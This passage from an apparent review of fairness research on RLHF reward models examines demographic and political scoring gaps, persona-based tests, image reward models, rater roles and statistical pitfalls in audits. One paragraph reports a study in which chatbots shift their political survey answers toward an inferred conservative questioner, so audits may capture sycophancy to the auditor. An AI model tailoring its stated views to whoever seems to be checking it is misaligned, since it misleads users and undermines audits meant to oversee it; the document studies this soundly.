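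The share of variation is the safer measure because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change it. On this measure, seven of the eight models roughly fit the paper's claim that better reward models are fairer, which gives the claim some support. The exception is Nemotron, the highest-ranked model and one of the paper's two main examples.

These score differences are unfair only if the abstracts are equally good. Song and colleagues argue that all the abstracts should get full marks for correctness and coherence because experts wrote them. But arXiv screens papers without peer review, and fields have different customs for abstracts. A mathematics abstract may be two sentences long and full of notation, while an economics abstract may summarise a whole argument. A reward model that overrates long answers would then score mathematicians lower even if it had no bias against them. Titles may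 also reveal more of the content in some fields than in others.

Comparing the models' rankings partly tests whether the scores reflect quality. Five of the other seven models rank the fields much as Nemotron does, with correlations above 0.8. The paper takes this as a sign of systematic bias, but real differences in quality would produce the same agreement, and overlapping teams of developers built three of the five. Eurus-RM-7b has a correlation of −0.74 with Nemotron, so it tends to favour the fields that Nemotron scores lower. Quality can't explain both rankings, so at least one of the two models must be responding to something else, such as length or style.

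Even a proven bias of this kind would not show that economists get worse answers than physicists. Each abstract answers a different prompt, so the lower average for economics mostly reflects score differences between prompts, which cancel out in training. To test whether a model works poorly for economists, an auditor would need several answers to the same economics question and a record of which answers economists preferred.

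### Answers in a group's voice

Li and colleagues do compare answers to the same question. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to imagine being a member of a particular group and answer questions on 710 controversial topics, such as whether to ban abortion or legalise internet gambling, in no more than 50 words each. They then averaged the reward scores for each group's answers. The table shows the groups whose answers had the highest and lowest averages for each attribute.

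| Attribute | Highest-scoring voice | Lowest-scoring voice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Working full-time (−5.28) | Homemaker (−6.52) | 1.24 |
| Religion | Non-religious (−6.33) | Buddhist (−7.23) | 0.90 |
| Ethnicity | White (−5.47) | Indigenous (−6.33) | 0.86 |
| Location | United States (−5.30) | Latin America and the Caribbean (−6.10) | 0.80 |
| Gender | Female (−5.47) | Non-binary (−6.02) | 0.55 |
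| Command of English | Advanced (−4.84) | Basic (−5.38) | 0.54 |
| Marital status | Never married (−5.41) | Widowed (−5.87) | 0.46 |
| Education | Secondary school (−4.92) | Vocational (−5.32) | 0.41 |
| Age | 25–34 (−5.37) | 55–64 (−5.64) | 0.27 |

The differences were statistically significant for every attribute except marital status, though only barely for age. Li and colleagues emphasise that non-religious answers scored higher than those of any religious group, with Muslim, folk-religious and Buddhist answers near the bottom. The gap is largest for employment, which they discuss less.

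For ethnicity and location, the researchers again suggest that the cause is uneven preference data, with more chatbot users in richer regions and many professional raters in Asia. This explanation holds only if the language model's portrayal of a group resembles what the group's members think, and nobody from the groups checked the answers.

The averages suggest that the voices do not represent real people. The education voices all score between −4.92 and −5.32, while the religion voices all score between −6.33 and −7.23. Everyone has both a level of education and a religion or lack of one, so if the voices represented real people, averaging over the population by education would give the same result as averaging by religion. No mixture of groups can make the two averages equal, because the ranges don't overlap. Even the non-religious voice scores more than a point below a typical education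 voice, although most non-religious people also went to school.

The most likely reason is that the instruction names an attribute and tells the language model to imagine having it, which invites an answer in which that attribute decides everything. A Buddhist asked about internet gambling might talk about addiction or tax revenue like anyone else, but a language model told to be a Buddhist is likely to mention attachment and suffering. The test then measures how the reward model scores a caricature. With a voice that has "basic" English, the problem may instead be that the language model imitates poor grammar, which the reward model would mark down for any writer.

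The ranking within religion may still be meaningful. Answers that appeal to a faith scored lower than answers that didn't, which would matter to a user who wanted religious advice. Li and colleagues could strengthen the result by asking members of each group to write their own answers or say which generated answers they would endorse. The published averages appear to come from a single reward model, which the paper doesn't name, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is among reward models.

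### From scores to outputs in image models

None of these text experiments included training a chatbot and checking whether its answers changed. Researchers have done something comparable with images. Developers of image generators use reward models to score how well a picture fits its caption and how much people would like it, then use the scores to filter and improve pictures.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test as the text studies on widely used image reward models. They scored sets of matched images that differ mainly in the perceived race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of white people highest. VQAScore ranked white people above Black people when the caption was positive and below them when it was negative, a bias that an auditor could miss by averaging over all the captions. When captions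 named an occupation, scores also tracked the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

The researchers also used the reward models to change pictures. An image generator starts from random noise, and they repeatedly adjusted that noise to raise the score, without changing the generator. In one experiment, the captions, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", mentioned no race or gender. Of the images that had shown Black people, a classifier labelled more than 80% as showing white people after optimisation with HPS or ImageReward. Of the images that had shown women, it labelled more than 39% as showing men after optimisation with ImageReward.

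In another experiment, the captions did state race and gender, and the researchers looked for sexualised content. Optimising with PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between images, raised the share of pictures flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Software made all of these judgements, and its errors affect the exact figures but are unlikely to explain changes this large.

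Matched images can differ in quality, just as matched texts can. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), which tests whether image reward models favour attractive faces, acknowledges that editing software may produce better pictures for some attributes than for others. To address this, it includes two scoring models that were not trained on human preference data. If those models show the same bias, the images or earlier training could explain it without raters' preferences.

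Magid and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It generally ranked photographs of Black people last among the racial groups. PickScore and HPS both start from CLIP and then learn from people's choices between pictures, so some of their bias could come from CLIP. A more balanced pool of raters would not necessarily remove that bias.

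## Comparisons with political and social opinion

Because PRISM does not record party or ideology, researchers have studied politics by scoring political statements and by comparing scores with opinion polls. The two methods seem at first to produce opposite results.

### Matched statements from left and right

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, built TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In a pair on business regulation, for example, one statement favors more rules to protect consumers and the environment, and the other favors fewer rules to promote innovation and growth. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements, with instructions to keep the two sides similar in style and length.

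Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none that were apolitical or assigned to the wrong political side. A small language model then classified every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 64.5% probability of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements express a conservative idea in language more typical of the left.

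Paired statements also sometimes differ in more than their political leaning. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as everyone else. The right-leaning statement is that marriage should be between a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A reward model could score the first higher because it criticises nobody, and might score a milder conservative statement quite differently.

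Fulay and colleagues scored the statements with three open reward models, and all three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The difference, measured in standard deviations, was smallest for the OpenAssistant model (under 0.5 billion parameters), larger for the RAFT model (3 billion), and largest for UltraRM (13 billion). The researchers describe this as bias growing with size, but warn that the models also differ in training data and method. Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from those of data and method.

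### Training on true and false statements

The lean might come from the tastes of the people who supplied the preference data. To remove that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: Wikipedia facts about people and things, school science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They built the reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with openly documented training data.

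The researchers trained models on 12 combinations of dataset and model size, five times each. Left-leaning statements still scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The researchers tested two ordinary explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, but they found it in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. The second was style. If false statements and conservative statements both used more words like "not", a reward model could learn to score both lower. To test this, they trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain that result, but it showed no clear relationship to the lean on the other three datasets.

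The paper also breaks the lean down by topic. For each topic, the table gives the average score of the right-leaning statements minus that of the left-leaning ones, calculated by adding the paper's overall coefficient to its coefficient for that topic. The two columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Open reward models | Models trained on true and false statements |
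|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Taxation is the only one of the 15 topics analysed on which the open reward models gave the conservative side higher scores. The truth-trained models showed a different pattern, leaning left most on labour unions, where people disagree mainly about values, and hardly at all on climate change, where scientific facts matter more. One would not expect this pattern if learning facts had pushed the models to the left.

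A useful control would be to train the same models to prefer the false statements. The political lean should reverse if a preference for truth causes it, but much of it should remain if it comes from Pythia or from the way GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements.

### Scores compared with survey answers

Yang compared seven open reward models, including UltraRM, with Americans' answers to 493 questions from Pew surveys. The questions cover science, politics, personal relationships and other subjects, with answer options on a scale, such as "very good" to "very bad". The answers come from 60 groups defined by 12 attributes such as age, income, religion, party and ideology.

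Yang turned the model's scores for the answer options into percentages, with each option's share proportional to e^(its score), and compared them with a group's percentages:

match = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages / largest possible distance)

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps people would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. On a four-point scale, the largest possible distance is three steps, which occurs when everyone in the group picks one end and the model puts 100% on the other. Yang averaged the match over all questions and ranked the groups for each model.

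The overall match with people varied mostly by model. In a similar comparison on PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver model to 0.93 for one based on Pythia. But the seven models ranked the Pew groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. Their rankings were most similar for groups defined by income (0.91) and party (0.83).

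The models best matched the opinions of people in the American South and people with less formal education. The match was also relatively close for people with incomes below $30,000 and people who neither supported a major party nor called themselves independent. It was relatively poor for some religious groups and for people who were very liberal or very conservative.

The finding about the South and education needs some caution. The rank correlations were only 0.45 for region and 0.42 for education, so the models' rankings were less consistent for these attributes than for income or party. Ranks also hide the size of a difference. A group could rank first for every model while matching it only slightly better than the last-ranked group does.

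### Why the two results seem to clash

Reward models do not match very liberal people best, although one might expect them to if they lean left. Differences in the models tested cannot fully explain this, because both studies included UltraRM. Part of the reason is that the studies cover different questions. Many of Pew's questions, such as whether a robot will take over the respondent's job, have little to do with left and right, so a political lean would hardly affect the match on them.

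Another possible explanation is that the reward models' percentages were close to an even split. Scores for short survey answers may differ very little, and a nearly even split is closest to the answers of groups whose members disagree. Neither paper tests this explanation for reward models, so it is only an inference, but an invented example shows that it is possible.

Suppose a question has four answers, ordered from most liberal to most conservative. Very liberal people choose them 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the time, moderates 25%, 30%, 25% and 20%, and very conservative people 3%, 7%, 20% and 70%. A reward model scores each answer 0.16 higher than the next more conservative one. The first row of the table shows the model's percentages and how well they match each group's.

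| | Percentages for the four answers | Match with very liberal people | Match with moderates | Match with very conservative people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 31, 27, 23, 19 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Policy trained on its scores | 80, 16, 3, 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

This reward model prefers the more liberal answer in every comparison, so a test with paired statements would correctly show a left lean. The survey comparison would show, also correctly, that the model matches moderates best.

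The second row shows the policy that training on these scores could produce. It assumes that the reference model is equally likely to give any of the four answers and that β, which limits how far training moves the policy, is 0.1. Training then multiplies the score differences by ten, and the policy matches very liberal people best. A survey comparison based on the reward model's own percentages can therefore misidentify the group that the trained policy will match best.

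There is good evidence for the same effect in language models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 language models. The models often favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the models' responses moved close to an even split among the options. GPT-4 came closest to the census results, but its responses were nearer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

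Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Pew surveys and the same number of groups as Yang. The closer a group's answers were to an even split, the better the language models tended to match that group. People with low incomes were closest to an even split among income groups, and moderates were closest among ideological groups. Yang's rankings also favour people with low incomes and put both political extremes near the bottom.

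This similarity supports the explanation without proving it. Some of Yang's models may have given quite uneven percentages. But even a model that gave 100% to one randomly chosen option on each question would tend to match groups that prefer the middle of the scale, because a middle answer is never far from any other. An auditor could test the explanation by ranking the 60 groups by how well they match an even split, then checking how closely that ranking matches Yang's.

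### Stereotypes and attempts at steering

Yang also tested whether the reward models prefer stereotypes, using two existing datasets. In BBQ, a question follows a short story, and the possible answers are a stereotyped one, an unstereotyped one and "unknown". One story has a Christian man and a Muslim man running from a bombing. In one version the Christian man confesses, so the story contains the answer. In the other nobody confesses, and the correct answer is "unknown". In StereoSet, the model scores three sentences that could follow a description of a person. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant.

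The models showed no common pattern. UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence for every group in StereoSet. BBQ provides enough information to identify the correct answer and StereoSet does not, so a model can understand a passage well and still favour a stereotype when the text doesn't settle the answer.

Beaver never gave "unknown" the highest score on any BBQ question. When Yang excluded the questions where "unknown" was correct, Beaver answered only 45% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing between the other two answers. It picked the stereotyped answer 50% of the time when that answer was correct and 60% of the time when it was wrong. Its apparent prejudice may therefore be due in large part to poor use of the information in the passage.

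Yang then tried to steer the models by adding information about a group to the prompt. One version described the person ("I was born as a female"), another told the model to answer as if it were a member of the group, and a third gave the person's answer to a survey question about the attribute. The effects were statistically significant but very small, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the added text. On StereoSet, steering made two models more likely to favour stereotypes and one less likely. (Reward models that developers train to use the rater's group are a different case.)

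Finished chatbots respond much more strongly to such information. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an ordinary prompt, all six leaned left on a political questionnaire, with average scores between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, their survey answers moved to the right. Shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left.

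The models that initially leaned further left also tended to move further right. The correlation was 0.80, but with only six models it could be partly due to chance. The paper interprets the pattern as adaptation to the audience rather than a fixed ideology. An audit of a chatbot may therefore measure how it treats the sort of person who seems to be running the audit, while its reward model could have a more stable underlying preference.

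### What a reward model inherits

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models keep some of the values in that text. They studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the rest on Meta's Llama.

The researchers had each model score single words as answers to 54 versions of a question about the greatest or worst thing in the world. Psychologists had already sorted the words into categories. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

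When scoring answers for the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Llama models therefore favored agency only relative to the Gemma models, since their top answers also included more communion words than agency words.

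Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before instruction tuning or reward model training. They also compared how likely the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models were to answer "Freedom" or "Love". In all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, the Llama model had the stronger relative preference for "Freedom".

To test the cause, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and preference data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early on, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. On a second dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model based on Qwen, a language model developed in China, was also tested, and its gap from the others remained even with that much data.

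Two GRM reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, and it might also preserve the model's values. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' audit, where the two GRM models had different agreement gaps by religion, though a preference for "love" or "freedom" need not have caused that difference.

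The experiment shows that raters are not the only source of a reward model's values. It does not show where a left lean comes from, because agency and communion are not political sides. Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral values. When asked about the greatest thing, the Llama models favoured authority and fairness more than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity more. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so each base model had a mixture of liberal and conservative values.

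Still, all of Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models started from Pythia, and a political lean inherited from it could explain why 11 of 12 leaned the same way. Repeating the training with several unrelated base models would test this.

### Must a well-behaved model lean left?

Finding the cause of a political lean does not show whether the lean is unfair. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a left lean is not unfair. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless, and Hagendorff claims that a model trained to be honest and harmless has to lean left.

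The argument about harm is that training models to avoid hate speech, harassment and content that excludes people brings the models' moral priorities closer to those of the left. This training aims to protect people from harm and unfair treatment, the moral concerns that liberals emphasise most. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and the sacred, but developers don't usually train models to honour those values.

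The argument about honesty is that an honest model accepts the scientific evidence on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject. A model that gave both positions equal weight would look more neutral but be less honest. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who call the political lean a problem are in effect arguing against training models to be safe and truthful.

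Hagendorff is right that a reward model can correctly agree with some groups more than others. If one group more often prefers answers with false medical claims, a good reward model should agree with that group less often, because equal agreement rates would require rewarding false claims.

However, the argument doesn't extend easily to the rest of politics. Honesty may settle whether people are warming the climate, but not how high taxes should be or whether a country should have the death penalty. Avoiding harm doesn't settle these questions either, because each side can point to harms that the other side's policy would cause. The third aim, helpfulness, hardly features in the argument. If a conservative wants the best case for a tax cut, a model can provide a strong one without saying anything false.

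The experimental evidence supports Hagendorff's argument less than the essay suggests. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as showing that training for truth increases the left lean, probably because of scientific consensus on subjects such as climate. But they measured the lean only after training, not before, and found it close to zero on climate. Hagendorff also traces political bias to the later stages of training, but Christian and colleagues' results make it less safe to assume that the original language model contributes nothing.

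Hagendorff acknowledges that many studies of political bias have poor methods, especially those that give language models questionnaires, but finds it convincing that so many reach the same result. Repeating a flawed test does not fix the flaw, so agreement between different kinds of test, such as questionnaires and paired statements, is better evidence that a political lean exists, though it does not show that the lean is unavoidable.

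Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly saw a left slant in some of the most popular language models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more people trusted the result. These findings are harder to reconcile with the claim that such a slant is inevitable. Hagendorff could reply that people may trust an answer that plays down an uncomfortable fact, so one would also need to check whether the more neutral answers were as accurate as the originals.

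The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes a different standard, under which AI systems should be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful views about values. This avoids Hagendorff's strongest objection to neutrality, which is that it gives false claims equal weight. The standard is harder to apply when the sides disagree about which parts of a question are factual, or about whether a view is so harmful that a chatbot should not stay neutral. Hagendorff would say that staying neutral about such a view is itself a moral choice.

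### What the raters are there to do

Whether a gap is unfair also depends on why developers ask raters for their choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

In what Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. In the 2022 paper on the method behind ChatGPT, for example, the researchers wrote that they were training the model to follow their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

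In the second role, raters supply evidence. They may know whether an answer is true, or their choices may show what a community finds offensive. In the third role, a random or representative group of raters has the authority to decide how the chatbot should behave, much as a legislature would, and the developer accepts the decision even when it disagrees.

A hypothetical reward model agrees with 75% of liberal raters' choices on political prompts and 60% of conservative raters' choices. If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement to more examples, the designers may have intended this gap. In that case, the reward model is working as intended, and the company is responsible for the choice. Users can still object to it.

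If raters' answers are used as evidence, the gap could be an error. A company that wants to know what Americans find offensive but hires few conservatives will get a wrong estimate, which a more representative group of raters would help correct. On a purely factual question, though, the gap may only mean that one group was wrong more often. In that case, the remedy is to check the facts or find raters with relevant knowledge.

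If raters have authority, the gap could mean that conservatives were denied a say they were entitled to, which would be a wrong even if the chatbot's answers were excellent. But a gap alone does not prove this, because even a representative group that decides by majority will overrule some of its members. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people who lose on one issue have a chance to win on others. An auditor should therefore check whether the same group loses on nearly every topic, which an average over topics cannot show.

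Coyne recommends different roles for different questions instead of one process for everything. Designers can decide on a chatbot's tone because it is their product. Questions of fact and questions about what a community finds offensive call for evidence. Political controversies call for authority. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a factual question, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot answers it.

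The division between evidence and political choice helps limit Hagendorff's argument. Climate science is a matter of evidence, so a reward model may properly score answers differently from raters who reject it. Whether to adopt a carbon tax is a political choice, and a developer can't justify favouring one side on the grounds that the science is settled.

Coyne also warns against mixing the roles. A company might advertise a representative group of raters while removing those who disagree with its staff. The designers would still make the decisions, but the public would appear to share responsibility for them. To detect this, an auditor needs to know how the company selected and removed raters, as well as the agreement rates.

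### What governments and laboratories ask for

In July 2025, a US executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These principles resemble the Manhattan Institute's standard, and applying them likewise requires deciding which questions are factual and which depend on values.

Some laboratories have adopted similar aims. Hagendorff quotes a 2025 statement in which Meta said that leading language models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contested issue. Hagendorff also notes that xAI has presented its chatbot, Grok, as an "anti-woke" alternative. A model designed to oppose one side, rather than explain both, could lean the other way.

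Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a chatbot matching requests from the left and the right, such as a request to argue for each side of a policy, and an AI judge checks whether both answers are equally thorough and willing. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts with different political slants. Both test the finished chatbot, so neither can show whether a bias came from the reward model, the base model or another part of training. Both also rely on AI judges, which could be politically biased themselves. Hall and his coauthors avoided that problem by asking people whether they saw a slant, but this measures how neutral an answer looks rather than how accurate it is.

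## How much of a measured gap is real

Measured agreement rates vary by chance, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is well above zero even when the reward model serves every group equally well.

Suppose ten groups each supply 500 preference pairs, and the model's true agreement rate is 65% in all of them. A rate measured on 500 pairs has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500), or 2.13 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such rates are on average 3.08 standard errors apart, so the expected gap is 3.08 × 2.13 = 6.6 points.

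The table gives the expected gap, in percentage points, when no real difference exists. The last two columns assume that each person supplies 19 pairs and that the model's errors on one person's pairs correlate at 0.05.

| Groups compared | 500 independent pairs per group | 500 pairs per group, 19 per person | 5,000 pairs per group, 19 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
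| 6 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 2.9 |

The measured gap tends to grow with the number of groups compared, so gaps for attributes with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable. In the PRISM audit by Li and colleagues, religion had the largest average gap, but it also had the most groups.

In that audit, the larger of two religion gaps was weaker evidence of a real difference. The reward model RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.22, meaning that differences at least this strong would turn up 22% of the time if the groups had equal rates. GRM-gemma2-2B had a smaller gap, 7.8 points, but a p-value of 0.0003. This can happen because the gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates, which may contain a handful of people, while the test gives more weight to groups with more data.

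### Many pairs from one person

Even those p-values are too small, because the test treats every pair as independent. If a reward model overrates long answers, a rater who dislikes them will disagree with it repeatedly, so another pair from that rater adds less information than a pair from someone new.

The standard correction multiplies the variance of a group's rate by

1 + (pairs per person − 1) × correlation

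At 19 pairs per person, 500 pairs come from only 26 people. With a correlation of 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1.9 and the standard error by √1.9, or 1.38, which raises the expected gap between ten groups from 6.6 to 9.0 points. Even a correlation this small means that individuals' agreement rates typically differ from the average by about 11 points.

The median of 19 comparisons per PRISM participant comes from Zhang and colleagues, who count each turn of a conversation once. Li and colleagues form six pairs from the four answers in an opening turn, so their audit has closer to 50 pairs per person. At the same correlation, the factor becomes about 3.45.

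Dividing the published chi-squared statistics by these factors gives a rough idea of which results would remain statistically significant. The table shows how many of the nine reward models still have a p-value below 0.05.

| Attribute | As published | Corrected for 19 pairs per person | Corrected for 50 pairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ethnicity | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Religion | 8 | 6 | 1 |

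The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true value could be higher or lower for each model. Still, the location gaps look hard to explain by chance, though chance could plausibly explain most of the religion gaps.

An auditor who has the raw data can avoid the assumption by shuffling people between groups at random, keeping each person's pairs together, and recalculating the gap after each of a few thousand shuffles. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is a p-value that accounts for small groups, the number of groups and repeated choices by the same person.

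### Other reasons for low agreement

A gap that remains after this test may come from the groups asking different questions, as they did in PRISM, rather than from the model failing to reflect a group's tastes.

The same difficulty arises in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), in which Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained models to predict whether individual Americans would label an online comment as toxic. Their basic model scored 68 for men and 62 for women on a 100-point accuracy measure. Men and women had mostly labelled different comments, so the difference may not reflect gender, and the researchers warn against comparing scores across groups.

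Groups can also differ in the highest agreement a reward model could reach with them, because members of some groups disagree more with each other. In a hypothetical example, a model agrees with 72% of one group's choices and 64% of another's. When the auditor gives both groups the same mix of topics, the figures become 70% and 65%. If the highest possible agreement is 80% for the first group and 75% for the second, the model falls 10 points short for both. The difference in topics then accounts for 3 points of the original 8-point gap, and the difference in internal disagreement accounts for the other 5.

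Raters who answer inconsistently can also create a gap. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of the choices that people in each of two groups would make on reflection. If 10% of the first group's recorded choices are slips, the measured rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If 20% of the second group's are slips, it is 68%. The model serves both groups equally well, but their measured rates differ by 6 points because the second group answered less carefully. If the auditor asked everyone twice, the first group would contradict itself 18% of the time and the second 32%.

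### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for participants who contradicted their own ratings. In 44 cases, a participant's scores for the same answer, from the same chatbot and to the same prompt, differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer at 87 and 54 when asking whether Kanye West is a good role model.

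The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, perhaps seeing the answer about Kanye as balanced one time and evasive the next. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

These cases do not show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected only those with scores at least 15 points apart. Their wider counts don't settle it either. In one, 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar items had conflicting scores. In another, which used the same threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs did. Only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs in the smaller count contained the same answer twice. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better. The larger count probably has the same flaw, since PRISM's 8,011 conversations could hardly contain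 tens of thousands of true repeats.

Some of the 44 cases may not be ratings repeated over time either. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two answers from the same chatbot, which can be identical. One of the repeated replies, scored 100 and 50, refers to earlier advice about investing, which would be odd if the two copies came from separate conversations.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a clearer rate. Its 100 participants rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. For three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. But rating the harm in a request is a different task from choosing between chatbot answers.

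For a fairness audit, the important question is whether some groups are less consistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, race, education, income and politics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency in PluriHarms, though with 97 people they could not rule out small effects. Slips that are equally common in every group make real gaps look smaller. If 10% of answers in each group are slips, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.

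Removing inconsistent raters can change whose views remain. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Repeating questions also misses raters who interpret the task differently but consistently. One group may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency check, but the gap between their ratings would come partly from the wording of the question.

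### Gaps that an audit can miss

All of these problems except uniform slips can make a gap look larger than it is. An audit can also miss a real gap if the answers it uses are too similar, since raters can choose only among the answers they see.

Zhang and colleagues compared the variety in people's preferences with the variety in chatbots' answers. They asked nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four answers to everyday prompts. One was a chatbot's default answer. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one struck a balance between them. They focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from secular to traditional values, and the other from self-expression to "survival" values, which stress economic and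 physical security.

People in every country varied widely on both the traditional-secular and survival-self-expression dimensions, but the English answers from the 21 language models tested were almost all on the secular and self-expression sides. That range covered only 41% of the human preference scores. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, as a developer might when collecting preferences, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30%.

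In an invented example, a reward model agrees with 70% of everyone's choices, except that it agrees with only 40% of religious raters' choices when one of the two answers is traditional. A single traditional answer in a set of four appears in three of the six pairs. If 15% of sets contain one, then 7.5% of pairs include it, and an audit would measure a gap of about 2 points between religious raters and everyone else. If 60% of sets contained one, the gap for the same reward model would be 9 points.

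The figure of 60% is realistic. Zhang and colleagues reached it by asking a model to write four answers at once that represent diverse, unnamed values. Survival answers rose to 53%. They then tested whether language models could learn each kind of value from PRISM's prompts, with GPT-4o picking the answer that best fitted the value. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones only slightly more often than chance. With the more varied answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o made the choices instead of people, the experiment shows what models can learn from a set of answers, not what any real group prefers.

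The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. With that overlap, an auditor can compare groups on the same answers and estimate how much people within each group disagree, neither of which is possible with PRISM.

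Gaps measured with deliberately varied answers would also need careful interpretation. These answers reveal conflicts that might seldom arise in ordinary training, because a policy that rarely writes a traditional answer gives the reward model few chances to score one wrongly. But a developer who wants the policy to offer traditional answers needs to know how the reward model will score them.

### How much a group tells you about a person

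Some researchers doubt that demographic groups are the right unit of analysis. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people to test how much group membership helps predict an individual's labels.

Their basic model had a separate output layer for each person. They added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation, then repeated the experiment with people shuffled into random groups. The average scores for women's labels were 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. They found no significant benefit for any group.

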